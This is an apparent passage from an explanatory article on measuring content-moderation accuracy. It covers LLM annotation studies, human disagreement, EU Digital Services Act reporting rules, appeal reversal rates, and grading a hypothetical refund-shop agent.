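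For the two questions with high agreement, Ruiz and colleagues took the majority's answer as the truth. For the other three, they compared the share of annotators who answered yes with the share of a model's five runs that produced a yes. If three of five annotators label a post intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. The Brier score is the average of these errors, so lower is better.

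The separate scores showed a difference between two versions of Google's Gemma 3 that majority labels would have hidden. The 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions did about equally well on the questions people agreed on. On intolerance, the smaller version better reflected how divided people were, with a Brier score of 0.17 compared with 0.31 for the larger one (lower is better).

None of the six models tested did well on every disputed question. All six scored worse than 0.25 when judging whether a post was mainly meant to entertain. A model that answered "50%" for every post could never score worse than that.

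One drawback of the method is that it sorts posts by question rather than individually. An openly racist post counts as disputed because it falls under the intolerance question, while a borderline political joke gets a firm majority label. Sorting posts individually would be more informative, but measuring disagreement reliably would take several annotators per post.

### Predicting where people will differ

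In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) used individual ratings to learn which comments need human attention. They took 1,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, a public collection that stores each annotator's rating. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why. Each copy was told to emphasise a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They then looked at whether the copies agreed and how similar their explanations were.

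Given one comment from the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement and one from the rest, the method ranks the first higher about 72% of the time. Measuring only how evenly the five votes split achieves 66%, so the explanations help a little. A platform could use the method to decide which posts get a second reader, but not to replace that reader, because it often fails to predict where people will disagree.

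Human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.59 on the 41 comments where the copies agreed for similar reasons and 0.34 on the 197 where they agreed for different reasons. This fits poorly with the researchers' advice to automate decisions when the copies agree for similar reasons. With only 41 comments, the difference could be chance, but a platform should check it before automating anything.

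### One answer or several

The best argument for giving each post a single label is that a platform has to either keep the post up or take it down, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Majumdar and colleagues therefore told their annotators to follow the written definitions instead of their intuition. This helped with the random posts, where discussion settled 21 of the 31 disagreements. But even with the refined guidelines, the annotators disagreed on 283 posts in the next two sets, and a third researcher's reading of the policy decided the labels for those posts.

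Preserving several answers makes sense when disagreement contains information. Wawer and Chudziak note that a comment about a cultural practice may seem offensive to moderators who don't know the context and acceptable to people within the community. If annotators from that community are always outnumbered three to two, a majority vote will discard their interpretation every time. However, they acknowledge that disagreement can also come from an unclear comment, missing context or careless rating, so a preserved answer may not reflect a real point of view.

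A platform could partly separate labeling noise from disagreement about the policy by showing annotators some of the same posts again a few weeks later. Annotators who contradict themselves were probably unsure or careless. If two annotators disagree and each gives the same answer again, they probably interpret the policy differently.

To grade an agent that enforces a policy, labelers should judge whether the policy forbids a post rather than whether they find it hateful. People can disagree about what they find hateful without anyone being wrong, but whether a clause forbids a post ought to have one answer. If it doesn't, the platform should rewrite the clause. The platform can score the agent against a single policy-based label and still publish how many of the agent's errors were on posts that split the labelers' vote.

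### What the EU requires platforms to publish

In all these studies, the researchers or their annotators made the final decision on labels. When a real platform grades itself, it usually makes that decision, and outsiders can challenge its figures only if they know how it produced them. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose some of this. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, online services must report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, and the largest platforms must report every six months. The first reports in a common format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

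*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the format in which platforms report on automated content moderation. Platforms have to give the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of automated system, and the largest ones must break these indicators down by official EU language. They must also explain and justify each indicator.

This improves on a single accuracy figure, but the instructions don't specify who decides whether a removal was correct. A platform could use its own staff's labels, or another model's. The instructions also call for recall "for automatically removed content", but a platform can't estimate recall unless it labels some posts that nobody flagged, as Pinterest does. Two platforms could both report 90% recall and mean different things. The accuracy requirement also covers only automated systems, so a platform doesn't have to publish an error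 rate for its human moderators.

Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* calls the accuracy information published up to that point "essentially meaningless". Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and former data scientist at Canva, recalls that in 2019 an expert group commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing precision and recall. Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. That is true, but the company could publish a range, as the refund shop does for its contested cases.

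The Act's data access rules may eventually produce better labels. Independent researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data from the largest platforms. If a platform gave them a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, they could label the sample themselves.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users in the EU can complain to the platform about a moderation decision and can also take the dispute to an outside settlement body. Under the reporting format, platforms must state how many decisions each route upheld, partly reversed or fully reversed. They must also state what percentage of the outside bodies' reversals they implemented, since those rulings are not binding. Meta also has an Oversight Board, which rules on a small number of cases that the board selects.

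Reversals are useful because somebody, sometimes from outside the company, has reconsidered the original decision. But appealed decisions are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 2% of the right ones, and every appeal is decided correctly. Of the 380 appeals, 200 succeed, so the reversal rate is 53%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. If users lost faith in appeals and contested only 5% of the wrong removals, the reversal rate would drop to 22% with just as many mistakes.

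Successful appeals reversed 2% of all removals. If those reversals were right, at least 2% of removals were wrong.

Successful appeals can suggest a large or small drop in moderation quality, depending on whether they are divided by all appeals or by all moderation actions. Davy reports that in late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from the previous quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, while the number that succeeded more than doubled. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore more than doubled, but successful appeals per action rose much less because actions had also roughly doubled. Meta probably made more wrong removals that quarter, but neither ratio shows whether a larger share of its removals was wrong.

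A platform can also lower its reversal rate by settling disputes early. Under the European Commission's instructions, a dispute counts as "omitted" instead of reversed if the two sides reach an agreement and the user withdraws it. Suppose an outside body would reverse 60 of 100 decisions. If the platform restores 40 of those 60 posts before the body rules, and the users withdraw their disputes, the published rate will be 20 reversals in 60 rulings, or 33%. Users benefit from getting their posts back sooner, but the published rate makes the original decisions look better than they were.

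The Oversight Board chooses which cases it hears, so its reversal rate is weak evidence of the error rate across millions of routine removals. A decision may also be reversed because the user later supplied context or because the Board interprets a vague rule differently. In either case, the first moderator's decision may have been reasonable.

### Agents that act under a company's policy

Other companies' policies also have vague clauses. Suppose the refund shop accepts returns "within 30 days of delivery" and "in reasonable condition". Two experts with the order record will rarely disagree about the date, but they may well disagree about whether headphones with worn ear pads are in reasonable condition.

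The shop should therefore report the agent's error rate for each clause alongside the rate at which the experts disagree. If the agent differs from the final label in 0.1% of decisions about dates and the experts hardly ever disagree, the differences are probably real mistakes. If it differs in 9% of decisions about condition and the experts disagree on 12%, the shop should first clarify the clause. For example, the clause could accept headphones that work and have no broken parts. Clarifying a policy is easier for a shop than for a platform, because a clearer definition of wear is unlikely to upset anyone as much as a new definition of hate speech.

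An outside labeller should also apply the published policy before seeing the shop's internal guidance. Suppose the guidance tells the agent to refuse any headphones with worn ear pads, but the published policy doesn't mention ear pads. A refusal is correct under the internal guidance, but a customer who relied on the published policy has good reason to object. The labeller should record the answer under each policy, so that the shop can see which complaints result from its unpublished rules and which from the agent.

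On Bluesky, 34.6% of near-moderated posts, which were found by searching for posts similar to known violations, were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. This suggests an efficient way for the shop to find difficult cases. It could search for decisions that resemble its confirmed errors and keep them separate from its random sample. The search would probably find both new mistakes and clauses that its experts interpret differently.

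Finally, the shop should track the complaints it settles quickly. If its staff refund anyone who threatens to take a refusal further, few disputes will reach an outside body and the agent will appear to make few mistakes. Some of those refusals will have been correct and the refunds given out of kindness, so the shop can't count them all as errors. It should have its experts label the original refusals without telling them that the customers got refunds.
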